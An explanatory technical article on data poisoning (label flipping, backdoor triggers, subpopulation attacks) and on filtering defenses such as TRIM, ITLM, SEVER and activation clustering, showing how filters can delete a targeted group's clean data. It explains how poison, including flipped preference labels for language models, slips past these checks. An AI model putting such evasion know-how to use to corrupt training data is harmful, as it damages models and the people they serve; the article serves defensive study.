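# Why defenses that filter poisoned training data trade targeted damage against clean accuracy

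## Poisoning attacks, filters and the two kinds of damage

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds false examples to a machine-learning system's training data, or alters existing ones. This can change how the trained system behaves without the attacker modifying the system directly. One common family of defenses, called filters here, scores every training example for suspicion, deletes the highest-scoring ones and trains on the rest. Filters often remove poison, but they also delete good examples, and may do so unevenly. If the attacker has targeted one small group in the data, a filter can delete that group's legitimate examples and leave the group worse off than before.

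### How poison enters a model

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which learn from pairs of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the word "cat", or a film review and the word "positive". A classifier's behavior depends on its parameters, which are thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. The *loss* on an example measures how far the model's answer is from the label, and training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the training set is small. Training usually relies on the *gradient*, a vector that gives how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased, and repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

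Each example has its own loss and gradient, so a defender can see which examples the model fits badly and which would change its parameters most in a training step. A neural network also computes a vector of activations at each layer, and the vector at the last hidden layer usually serves as the network's *representation* of the input. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have representations that are close together.

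Ordinary training does not check where examples come from. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages linked from Reddit. A page was included if at least three users had interacted with its link, so an attacker with a few accounts could have added their own pages. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning as an adversarial attack during training and dates the first known case to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), research has since spread from classical models to deep networks, online learning and large language models.

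The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker attaches wrong labels to realistic inputs. A *poison point* is any training example that an attacker inserted or altered, and a *clean point* is any other training example.

### Four kinds of attack

What separates the main attacks is which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and which it must go on getting right.

In an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to fail broadly and doesn't need to preserve its accuracy on any inputs. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) compare this to a denial-of-service attack in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. In their medical case study, an attack on a regression model (one that predicts a number instead of a class) changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by an average of 93% for 75% of patients. Harm on that scale shows up in routine accuracy measurements,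 which is why NIST considers availability attacks usually detectable.

A targeted attack aims at particular inputs the attacker picks in advance, perhaps a single photograph. Predictions on all other inputs should stay the same, and the harm does not carry over to new inputs that resemble the chosen ones.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data so that the model fails on inputs that carry the trigger and works normally on all natural inputs. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a street-sign classifier whose training data contained stop signs with a small sticker, labeled as speed limits. The trained model read ordinary stop signs correctly but classified any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry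 (2018) planted a trigger with 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The model misclassified about 90% of the test images that carried the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92–93%, the level of a clean model.

A subpopulation attack tries to raise a model's error on a small group of natural inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen, without affecting the rest. The attacker doesn't have to alter any input at test time. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues identify the group (the *subpopulation*) either by shared attributes such as age and race or by clustering inputs in a model's representation. In a test on a network trained on 7,000 images to classify faces by gender, 29 poison points raised the error on one group by 50 percentage points. Attacks on the network's five worst-hit groups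 raised the error on all other faces by 2.9 points on average.

*Fragile Giants* (2024) counts backdoors as targeted attacks, while NIST classes both backdoor and targeted attacks as violations of integrity rather than availability. The distinction between backdoors and other targeted attacks matters for filters because a backdoor trigger gives poison points a feature that no clean point shares. Label-flipped members of a natural group differ from the group's clean members only in their label.

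### Target damage and collateral damage

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, in the 2021 version of their paper, measure an attack by two numbers. Let $f_{\text{clean}}$ be the model that a learning algorithm produces from the clean training set, and $f_{\text{pois}}$ the model that the same algorithm produces from that set with the poison points added. Let $g(x)=1$ if input $x$ belongs to the attacked group and $g(x)=0$ otherwise. (The paper writes $\mathcal{F}$ for $g$ and calls it a filter function, which has nothing to do with filters as defenses.) Then

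$$\text{Target}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(f_{\text{pois}}(x)\neq y)-\mathbb{1}(f_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y)\;\big|\;g(x)=1\big]$$

$$\text{Collateral}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(f_{\text{pois}}(x)\neq y)-\mathbb{1}(f_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y)\;\big|\;g(x)=0\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is an indicator function, which equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false (Severi and Oprea, 2021, *Poisoning attacks*, course notes). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ with true labels $y$. *Target damage* is therefore the poisoned model's error rate on the attacked group minus the clean model's, and *collateral damage* is the same difference on all other inputs. In practice, the average runs over held-out test data that the attacker has not seen.

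If $g$ selects a single input, the attack is targeted. If $g$ selects every input, it is an availability attack, and no inputs remain on which to measure collateral damage. For a backdoor, the target average must be taken over inputs with the trigger added, since natural data rarely or never contains it.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses a different measure, counting an attack as successful once the model gives the attacker's label to a set share of the targeted group's clean training examples. This measure does not subtract the errors a clean model would have made anyway, so its results do not translate directly into target damage.

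Suppose a training set holds 10,000 clean photographs of vehicles, 200 of which show white vans. An attacker adds 200 more photographs of white vans, labeled "truck". The test set has 5,000 photographs, 100 of them white vans. The defender then uses a filter to delete 400 training examples and retrains the model.

| Model | Errors on 100 white vans | Target damage | Errors on 4,900 others | Collateral damage |
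|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 10 | – | 490 (10%) | – |
| Poisoned data | 50 | 40 points | 539 (11%) | 1 point |
| Poisoned data, then filtered | 60 | 50 points | 637 (13%) | 3 points |

The attack alone raises the overall error rate from 10% to 11.8%, which a defender could easily attribute to chance or a bad batch of photographs. The error rate on white vans rises from 10% to 50%, but the defender won't see this without testing white vans separately.

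In the last row, the filter makes both numbers worse. Suppose that 100 of the 400 deleted examples were poison and 300 were clean, and that 150 of the clean ones were correctly labeled white vans. The filter has removed half of the poison, but the model now learns about white vans from 50 correctly labeled photographs and 100 mislabeled ones, instead of 200 of each. Deleting clean examples from the attacked group has the same effect on the balance of labels as adding poison. The other 150 clean deletions were useful examples of other vehicles, and losing them increased collateral damage.

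In this case, the attack caused 40 points of target damage and the filter added 10. Of the 3 points of collateral damage, the attack caused 1 and the filter 2. The filter's share is a net figure because removing poison lowers the error, while removing clean points can raise it. Running the filter on data without poison isolates the effect of removing clean points. If a study reports only the final error, readers cannot tell whether the attack or the filter caused the damage.

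The effect also appears in experiments. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues produced it on a small synthetic data set, where the defense TRIM mistook the group's real members for poison and deleted them. In the regression tests in *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) found that most of the simpler filters they tried did worse than no filter, because they mostly removed good points and so gave the remaining poison more weight.

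### Rates and symbols

The *poison share*, $\varepsilon$, is the number of poison points divided by the total number of training points. The *group poisoning rate*, $\rho$, is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean training points in the attacked group. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 200/10,200, or about 2%, and $\rho$ is 1. The filter cut the poison share to about 1% but doubled the ratio of poison to clean points within the group, so it would have looked successful to someone tracking only $\varepsilon$.

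A filter's *removal budget* is the number or share of examples it is told to delete. Three rates describe how well it spends that budget:

- *Recall* is the share of the poison that the filter removes: 100 of 200, or 50%.
- *Precision* is the share of the removed points that are poison: 100 of 400, or 25%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of the clean points that the filter removes: 300 of 10,000, or 3%.

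Precision equals recall multiplied by the ratio of poison points to deleted points. A filter that deletes twice as many points as there are poison points therefore has a precision of at most one half, even if it catches all the poison. The false-positive rate can also mislead, because it averages over the whole data set. Here the overall rate is 3%, but the rate is 75% among white vans and 1.5% among other vehicles.

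Readers who go on to the original papers should beware of the letter $\alpha$, which stands for four different quantities in three of them.

| Where | Meaning of α | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, on regression | Poison points divided by all clean points | $\varepsilon=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ |
| Jagielski and colleagues, on subpopulations: experiments | Poison points divided by clean points in the attacked group | $\rho$ |
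| Jagielski and colleagues, on subpopulations: theory | Share of the data distribution that belongs to a group | Group weight |
| Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* | Fraction of training examples kept | 1 minus the removal budget, as a share |

In the regression paper, an $\alpha$ of 1 thus means that half of the training set is poisoned. In the subpopulation experiments it can mean a few dozen poisoned points among thousands, and in Shen and Sanghavi's algorithm it means that the filter deletes nothing. Tran and colleagues also use $\varepsilon$ in two ways, for a fraction in their theory and for a count in their algorithm.

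### The case for filtering

Five filters recur throughout the literature on these attacks.

- **TRIM**, from the regression paper by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, fits a model, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits on those, and repeats.
- **ITLM** (iterative trimmed loss minimization, which some papers abbreviate as ILTM) is Shen and Sanghavi's version of the same alternation, for any model with a loss, deep networks included.
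- **SEVER**, from Diakonikolas and colleagues, removes the examples whose gradients stick out furthest along the direction in which the gradients vary most.
- **Activation clustering**, from Chen and colleagues, splits the representations of each class into two clusters and tests whether one of them looks like poison.
- **Spectral signatures**, from Tran and colleagues, removes the examples in each class whose representations stick out furthest along their direction of greatest variation.

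The designs differ a good deal, but the argument for expecting any of them to help rests on the same three premises.

The first concerns ranking, since the score must place poison points above clean ones. NIST traces this kind of data cleaning to the insight that poisoned samples are "typically different" from regular ones, and each method measures that difference in its own way. Shen and Sanghavi, for example, observed in four settings that a network in training gets clean examples right earlier than corrupted ones, so a high loss early on is a sign of corruption. But the scores usually come from a model trained on the poison, and if the poison has changed that model enough, poison points will look normal and clean points suspicious. Statisticians call it *masking* when outliers distort a fit so much that they escape detection, and *swamping* when good points come to look like outliers.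 The two often occur together, and *masking* here refers to both.

The second premise is that the removal budget is right, because even a good ranking needs a cut-off. The defender seldom knows how much poison there is. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) ran TRIM with several guesses between 0 and 10% and found that errors in both directions reduced accuracy, because low guesses left poison in the data and high ones removed clean points that carried useful information. For activation clustering, the premise is slightly different, because the size of the suspect cluster determines how much data is removed.

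With a perfect ranking and an exact budget, a filter would delete every poison point and no clean ones. A defender who doubts the ranking will want a larger budget to catch low-scoring poison, but that also deletes more clean points. The third premise is that the clean points removed by mistake are replaceable, meaning that the model can learn the same thing from the remaining data. This is often a fair assumption for most of a large data set. In the invented example, the filter deleted 150 of the 9,800 other vehicles, and if those 150 were ordinary cars, thousands of similar photographs remained. But it also deleted 150 of the 200 white vans, and the only other white vans in the training set were labeled "truck".

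## How TRIM, ITLM and SEVER remove high-loss and high-gradient examples

TRIM, ITLM and SEVER all fit a model to the suspect data and use it to choose which examples to delete. TRIM and ITLM choose them by their loss, and SEVER by their gradients. Jagielski and colleagues, in their paper on subpopulations, list all three as defenses against availability attacks. In their original tests, mainly on such attacks, labeling errors and backdoors, the methods mostly worked well. Their theorems bound an error over most or all of the data, so errors on a small group can still be very large.

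### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues built TRIM for linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$ as $w^\top x+b$. An example's *residual* is the gap between its recorded value and the model's prediction. The usual loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared residuals. Some versions, such as ridge and LASSO, add a penalty for large weights.

Suppose the training set holds $n$ clean points and $p$ poison points, or $N=n+p$ in all. A defender who knew which points were poison would fit the model to the $n$ clean ones. TRIM instead searches for the $n$ points that a linear model can fit best:

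$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ \mathcal{L}(D^{I},\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |I|=n$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters $(w,b)$, $I$ for the set of points kept, and $D^I$ for the data in that set. Trying every possible set is out of the question. With 1,000 clean points and 50 poison points, there are about $10^{86}$ ways to choose which 50 to drop. TRIM therefore alternates between two easy problems:

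1. Choose $n$ of the $N$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all $N$ points, including those left out.
3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals and refit the model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept points stops falling.

TRIM scores all $N$ points in every round, so a point it drops early can come back later. The defender has to supply $p$, the number of points to drop. Some poison may survive, but Jagielski and colleagues argue that surviving poison must lie close to the legitimate points and so does little harm.

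TRIM always stops because the loss never rises from one round to the next and there are only finitely many sets of points to select. Switching to the points with the smallest residuals cannot raise the loss for a fixed model, and refitting the model cannot raise it for a fixed set of points. In the original experiments, TRIM needed at most a few dozen rounds.

In a toy example, a company wants to learn its fare per kilometer from five taxi rides. Four are genuine and cost $1 per kilometer, and the fifth is a fake 5-kilometer ride for $0. For simplicity, the fitted line must pass through zero, so the fare per kilometer is $w=\sum xy/\sum x^2$, where $x$ is a ride's distance and $y$ is its fare. TRIM is set to drop one ride.

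Suppose the random start contains the rides of 1, 2 and 4 kilometers and the fake. The fit is $w=(1+4+16+0)/(1+4+16+25)=21/46$, or about 46 cents. If it contains the rides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometers and the fake instead, the fit is $w=14/39$, or about 36 cents.

| Ride | Recorded fare | Residual at 46 cents | Residual at 36 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | $1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 2 km | $2 | 1.09 | 1.28 |
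| 3 km | $3 | 1.63 | 1.92 |
| 4 km | $4 | 2.17 | **2.56** |
| 5 km (fake) | $0 | **2.28** | 1.79 |

The fake ride has the largest residual, 46 cents, so TRIM drops it. TRIM then refits to the four genuine rides and gets the right answer, exactly $1 per kilometer. Another round changes nothing, so TRIM stops.

At 36 cents, the genuine 4-kilometer ride has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it and keeps the fake one. This leaves the same four rides it started with, so the refit gives 36 cents again and TRIM stops. Its loss is 2.24, against zero for the correct solution, but neither step alone can lower it. This is a *local optimum*, and the correct solution is the *global optimum*. Four of the five possible starts lead to the correct solution, but from this one TRIM drops the genuine ride most like the fake one.

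### ITLM

Statisticians have trimmed losses in regression since the 1980s. TRIM does so by alternating between selecting points with small residuals and refitting. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) traces this approach back to TORRENT, an earlier regression method from 2015. Shen and Sanghavi extended the approach to neural networks.

In each round, ITLM keeps a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the lowest current loss. It usually starts from a model trained on all the examples, whereas TRIM starts from a random subset. The larger difference is that ITLM refits the model by *stochastic gradient descent*, because a neural network has no exact solution as linear regression does. Each step adjusts the parameters using the gradients of a small random batch of the kept examples.

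The user chooses the number of steps per round. With one step, ITLM selects a new set of examples after every parameter update, while with many steps, each round amounts to a full training run. For neural networks, Shen and Sanghavi preferred many steps, because a badly chosen set can skew a single gradient step more easily than a full run. They also reset the network to random weights at the start of each round to make it less likely to get stuck near a bad solution.

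A large network can eventually memorize wrong labels, and by then the loss on a mislabeled example is as low as on a clean one. For this reason, Shen and Sanghavi cut the first four rounds of training short on CIFAR-10 and trained fully only afterwards. ITLM therefore scores examples by their loss early in training, when the network has learned common patterns but has not yet fitted the exceptions. Rare clean examples may also be among those exceptions.

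*Quantile-based Loss Filtering* selects examples during gradient descent by comparing their losses with a threshold. Its analysis allows for outliers below the threshold and bounds the harm they can do.

### SEVER

Loss measures harm only indirectly, because the defender cares about how far an example has moved the model. SEVER, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, uses gradients, which measure this more directly. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples roughly cancel out. If poison has moved the parameters a long way, its gradients must be large and point in a common direction, while the clean gradients add up to a push in the opposite direction. The gradients therefore vary unusually widely along that direction.

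To find the direction, SEVER takes these steps:

1. Train the model on all the current examples and compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example's loss at the fitted parameters.
2. Subtract the average gradient $\bar g$ from each one. This is called centering.
3. Stack the centered gradients as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction of unit length along which the centered gradients have the largest sum of squares.
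4. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared projection onto $v$.
5. Remove high-scoring examples, retrain and repeat.

The direction of a gradient matters as well as its length. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, and a clean example's gradient has a component of size 1 in each coordinate, for a total length of 10. Each poison example's gradient has length 5 and points along the same single coordinate. A filter that ranked examples by gradient length would delete the clean example first. But if $v$ lies along the coordinate the poison shares, SEVER gives each poison example a score of 25 and the clean example a score of 1.

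Squaring the projection discards its sign, so an example that pushes the model in the opposite direction from the poison can score as high as one that pushes it in the same direction. This is a problem when the poison consists of mislabeled members of a real group. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the gradient on an example is its feature vector multiplied by the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 0 or 1. Suppose the attacker labels copies of a group's members as 1 when the true label is 0, and the poisoned model gives them a probability of 0.6. The multiplier is $0.6-1=-0.4$ for a poison point and $0.6-0=0.6$ for a clean member with the same features. The two gradients point in opposite directions and the clean one is longer, so the clean member gets the higher score if we ignore centering.

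Diakonikolas and colleagues describe two removal rules. The rule in their theorem draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score, removes every example at or above it, and stops once the gradients no longer vary too much along $v$. In their experiments they used a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of examples, those with the highest scores, in each of a fixed number of rounds. For classification they also centered and filtered the two classes separately, which improved the results. Filtering by class accounts for groups that the labels identify, but not for groups within a class.

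### The original experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three data sets: warfarin doses, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each, used a third for training, and varied the poison share from 4% to 20%. With ridge and LASSO regression, TRIM's test MSE stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, except on house prices with LASSO, where it was 6.42% lower.

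Older methods did much worse. On the house data, the strongest attack multiplied the MSE of undefended ridge regression by about 60. Defending with Huber regression, a standard robust method that gives large residuals less weight, more than tripled that error. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such failures to the design of their attacks, which made the poison points too similar to the clean data to stand out as outliers.

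In these tests the attacker tried to raise overall error, and the researchers measured success by the average error on a whole test set. The attacks therefore had to shift the whole fitted line, and poisoned points that do this tend to have large residuals once the line moves back. The researchers did not test attacks on one small group.

The evidence for SEVER is similar. Diakonikolas and colleagues, including Jacob Steinhardt, trained a spam classifier on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus and poisoned it with an attack that Steinhardt had helped design to get past data-cleaning defenses. They tried 96 settings of the attack. With 1% poison, SEVER's worst-case error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for the baselines and 3% for a model trained without poison. In a second test, they predicted the activity of drug compounds from 410 features. With 10% poison, SEVER's mean squared error was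 1.42, compared with 1.51–2.33 for the baselines and 1.23 without poison.

| Test | No poison | SEVER | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam, 1% poison (error rate) | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% |
| Drug activity, 10% poison (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

SEVER clearly beat its rivals on the spam data, though its error was still more than twice the clean model's. Its lead over the best baseline was narrower on the drug data. With 3% poison on the spam data, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5% because some poison could be detected only after other poison had been removed. A third round of filtering largely fixed this.

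On the drug data with little poison, every method gave a lower error than training on the unpoisoned data. Diakonikolas and colleagues attributed this to the filters removing a few natural outliers, and TRIM's improvement on house prices may have a similar cause. Removing unusual clean points can lower the average error, but the average doesn't show how well the model predicts unusual houses or compounds.

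Shen and Sanghavi tested ITLM on wrong labels of two kinds. *Random* errors replace a label with any other at random. *Systematic* errors always replace one class with the same wrong class, which gives the network a more consistent false signal. ITLM kept 5 percentage points fewer examples than the true share of clean data. On CIFAR-10 the test accuracies included these:

| Correctly labeled share and type of error | Trained on all data | ITLM | Trained on clean data only |
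|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 90%, systematic | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 30%, random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 90%, random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

ITLM recovered much of the lost accuracy, and more of it when most labels were correct. But on handwritten digits with 70% or 90% of the labels correct and random errors in the rest, it scored less than a tenth of a point below ordinary training.

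Shen and Sanghavi also tested backdoors on CIFAR-10 with four pairs of classes. The poison made up 5% of the images in one class, and ITLM discarded 2% of the training set in each round. Without a defense, the network assigned the attacker's label to 96–98% of test images with the trigger. With ITLM, it did so for only 0.1–1.3%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about half a point at most. Since 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images and the attack used only about 250, most of the discarded images must have been clean, but the network evidently had enough similar images left. Shen and Sanghavi report poor results without the short early rounds.

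In one experiment, ITLM was used to train an image generator on handwritten digits, the clean data, mixed with pictures of clothing. ITLM removed the clothing pictures when they made up 20% of the images. When they made up 40%, it failed, and by the fifth round it had begun to filter out the digits instead.

Trimming still works well when corrupted examples produce large losses. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 2,000 images of the digits 0 and 1. Flipping 1% of the labels cut its accuracy from 99.1% to 89.3%. A trimmed version that kept 95% of the data gave every corrupted example a weight of zero and raised accuracy to 98.4%. Zeros and ones look very different, so a flipped label produces a large loss under any reasonable model.

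Two other recent experiments had less favorable conditions. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) studies models whose predictions feed an optimization problem. Trimmed regression, given the exact corruption rate, was the best method tested against random noise. The researchers then replaced the noise with a small shift in the direction that most easily changed the final decision. The shift changed the best decision for every corrupted point but was too small to stand out among the residuals. Trimming then discarded clean points as often as corrupted ones and did worse than no defense in 84% of the runs.

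*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapted TRIM to the pairs of ranked answers that developers use to train language models to follow human preferences. In the experiment, 30% of the rankings were flipped at random and TRIM discarded 30% of the pairs. Its precision and recall in finding the flipped pairs were both about 0.30, the same as discarding pairs at random, so its result was close to that of ordinary training.

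In all these experiments, trimming succeeded when corruption produced a visibly larger loss and failed when it did not. A corrupted point's loss did not reliably indicate how much damage it did, as the small shift in the optimization problem shows.

### TRIM's guarantee and the points it leaves out

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound on TRIM's error that holds however the attacker chooses the poison. Write $q=p/n$ for the number of poison points per clean point, which the paper calls $\alpha$. Let $\theta^\star$ be the model fitted to the clean data $D_{\text{clean}}$ alone, and let $\hat\theta$ be the global optimum of TRIM's search on the poisoned data. Then, if $q<1$, some set $D'$ of $(1-q)n$ clean points satisfies

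$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-q}\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{clean}},\theta^\star)$$

Keeping all the clean points and using $\theta^\star$ is a feasible solution to TRIM's optimization problem, so the global optimum has a loss no higher than this solution's. TRIM keeps $n$ points, of which at most $qn$ are poison, so at least $(1-q)n$ are clean. Without a penalty on the weights, the squared errors on these clean points sum to no more than the total over all $n$ kept points. Dividing by $(1-q)n$ instead of $n$ gives the factor $1/(1-q)$.

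With $n=1{,}000$ clean points and $q=0.05$, there are 50 poison points, and TRIM keeps 1,000 of the 1,050 total. The theorem guarantees that the model fits at least 950 clean points with error at most $1/0.95 \approx 1.053$ times the ideal loss. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 50 clean points, which could be an entire subpopulation. At $q=0.2$ the factor is only 1.25, but 200 of the 1,000 clean points are uncovered.

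A simple example shows how TRIM can delete genuine data and keep the poison. In a dataset of 1,000 people, the model's only feature marks whether a person belongs to a group of 50. The recorded values average 0.2 for group members and 0.5 for everyone else, with a variance of 0.01 around each average. The ideal model learns the two averages and has an MSE of 0.01. An attacker then adds 50 fake group members, each with a value of exactly 0.8, and TRIM has to drop 50 points. If it drops the fakes, the MSE on the remaining points is 0.01. If it drops the genuine members, the model fits the fakes perfectly and the MSE is only 0.0095. The global optimum is therefore to delete the whole genuine group and keep the fakes.

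The theorem still holds here, because the 950 other people have an MSE of 0.01, within the permitted 0.0105. But the model now predicts 0.8 instead of 0.2 for the genuine members, so their MSE is about 0.37, or 37 times the ideal. The average over all 1,000 clean points is 0.028, nearly three times the ideal.

Jagielski and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem. They state informally that for $q$ up to 0.2, the poisoned model's error is at most 1.25 times the ideal, without mentioning uncovered points. This relies on what they call the stationary assumption, that any large subset of the clean data represents the rest. When $q$ is small, any model's error on $D'$ is then close to its error on all the clean data, whichever $D'$ is chosen.

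$D'$ consists of clean points that TRIM kept because of how well they fit a model the attacker had influenced, so it is not a random subset. For a random subset, it would be reasonable to assume that the deleted points resemble the others. If someone deletes 50 of 1,000 people at random, for example, a group of 50 will lose two or three members. With TRIM, that assumption is weakest when the attack targets a small group.

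The theorem's bound also concerns the global optimum $\hat\theta$, whereas TRIM guarantees only a local one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the start in the taxi example that ended at 36 cents per kilometer. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM may miss the global optimum, but point to their experiments, in most of which the poisoned error was less than 1.01 times the ideal. These results are good evidence for the attacks they ran, but not for attacks that make a wrong solution the best one under TRIM's own objective. This happens in the group of 50, where a better search would only find the wrong answer more reliably.

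### What the theorems for ITLM and SEVER assume

For linear regression where the attacker can corrupt only the outputs, but arbitrarily, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round of ITLM at least halves the distance between the model's parameters and the true ones, up to an extra term that depends on the noise. This term does not vanish as the data grows, so ITLM can settle near the true parameters without reaching them. The proof also requires ITLM to keep a smaller share of the data than is actually clean, so it discards some clean points even when it removes all the poison.

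The theorem also requires every sufficiently large subset of the examples to contain enough information about every parameter. Shen and Sanghavi call such a data set *regular*. In the example with the group of 50, the other 950 people form a large subset with no information about the group's average. A data set that includes a small group with its own feature fails the condition, at least when the subsets are small enough to leave the group out.

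A second theorem in the same paper covers data from several sources, each with its own relation between inputs and outputs. If ITLM starts close enough to one source's true parameters, and that source supplies a larger share of the data than ITLM keeps, ITLM converges to the neighborhood of those parameters. This is useful if the other sources are corrupted. But the theorem also applies if they are a legitimate minority whose outputs follow a different rule, and ITLM then learns the dominant relation and discards the minority's examples as if they were corrupted.

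SEVER's theorem covers a wider range of models and stronger attackers. Diakonikolas and colleagues allow the attacker to inspect the data and replace any fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, inputs and outputs alike. Let $\bar f(w)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ over the whole population from which the clean data comes. They assume that the gradients of the good examples have bounded covariance at every $w$, meaning that their variance along any direction is at most $\sigma^2$. They also assume that the average gradient of the good examples is within $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the population's. With probability at least 9/10, and with no limits on the parameters, SEVER then returns a model for which

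$$\|\nabla\bar f(w)\|\ \le\ \gamma+O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

The number $\gamma$ measures how imprecisely the underlying training method finds a flat point of the loss. The bound means that the population's average loss is nearly flat at the returned model, so small changes to the parameters would barely reduce it. If the average loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and the parameters lie within a convex region of radius $r$, the model's average loss is within $O((\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\gamma)r)$ of the lowest possible. The bound does not grow with the number of parameters, which was the main advance over earlier methods.

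All of this concerns $\bar f$, an average over the population. If a group makes up 1% of the population and everyone else's loss stays the same, the group's average loss can rise by 100 times as much as the overall average. A low bound on the overall average may therefore barely limit the group's loss.

The covariance assumption only partly limits the damage. Suppose a group with a share $\pi$ of the population has an average gradient at distance $\Delta$ from everyone else's. This difference contributes $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. For a group of 1%, this contribution stays below $\sigma^2$ as long as $\Delta$ is less than about $10\sigma$, so a small group can differ sharply from the rest without violating the assumption. If it differs even more, the theorem requires a larger $\sigma$, and the guarantee weakens for everyone. Diakonikolas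 and colleagues note that gradients in real data often vary greatly along a few directions, and suggest a version of SEVER that could take advantage of this.

The bound cannot protect every small group, because an attacker who may replace any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data can replace all the members of a group of that size. The theorem still applies to the remaining data, but the training set then contains no genuine members of that group for any method to learn from.

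SEVER's guarantee also allows the filter to remove some clean examples. On average, each round removes at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones, but an individual run can do worse by chance. The proof therefore gives a limit that holds with probability 9/10: SEVER removes no more than $10\varepsilon n$ clean examples in total. With 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, that limit is 100 clean examples, and the theorem doesn't rule out that all 100 could belong to the same group.

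## How activation clustering and spectral signatures look for backdoors

A network with a successful backdoor fits the poison about as well as it fits the clean data, so by the end of training a poison point has a low loss and a small gradient. This makes backdoors hard to detect with filters based on loss or gradients. ITLM avoided this problem by scoring examples early in training. Tran and colleagues tested the family of robust training methods that includes SEVER on their own backdoors and found that these methods could not reliably detect the poison.

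Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine a model's internal representations of the training data. For example, a street-sign classifier with a sticker backdoor recognizes a real speed-limit sign by its shape and numerals, but it labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the sticker. The two images get the same label through different activations. Both methods search each class for such a difference.

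### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues has six steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations at the last hidden layer.
3. Group the resulting vectors by class.
4. Compress each vector to a few numbers.
5. Split each class into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

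Step 4 is necessary because distances between very long vectors don't reliably show which vectors are similar. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data, and kept ten of them. Keeping six or fourteen worked about as well.

In step 5, k-means places two centers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, so that the compressed vectors $z_i$ lie close to one or the other:

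$$\min_{c_1,c_2}\ \sum_i \min\big(\|z_i-c_1\|^2,\ \|z_i-c_2\|^2\big)$$

K-means alternates between assigning each vector to the nearer of two centers and moving each center to the average of the vectors assigned to it. Like TRIM, it can stop at a local optimum.

K-means returns two clusters for any class, poisoned or not, so the defense relies on step 6 to tell poisoned classes from clean ones. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this step.

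The activation clustering test that needs the least computation compares the sizes of the clusters. A defender who believes that at most 20% of a class can be poison treats any cluster with less than 20% of the class's examples as poison.

Another test uses the *silhouette score*, which measures how distinct the two clusters are. Let $a_i$ be the average distance from vector $i$ to the others in its own cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to those in the other cluster. Then

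$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the score for the class is the average of the $s_i$. If a vector's average distance is 4 to its own cluster and 5 to the other, it scores 0.2. When the class average is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no trusted clean data to calibrate it.

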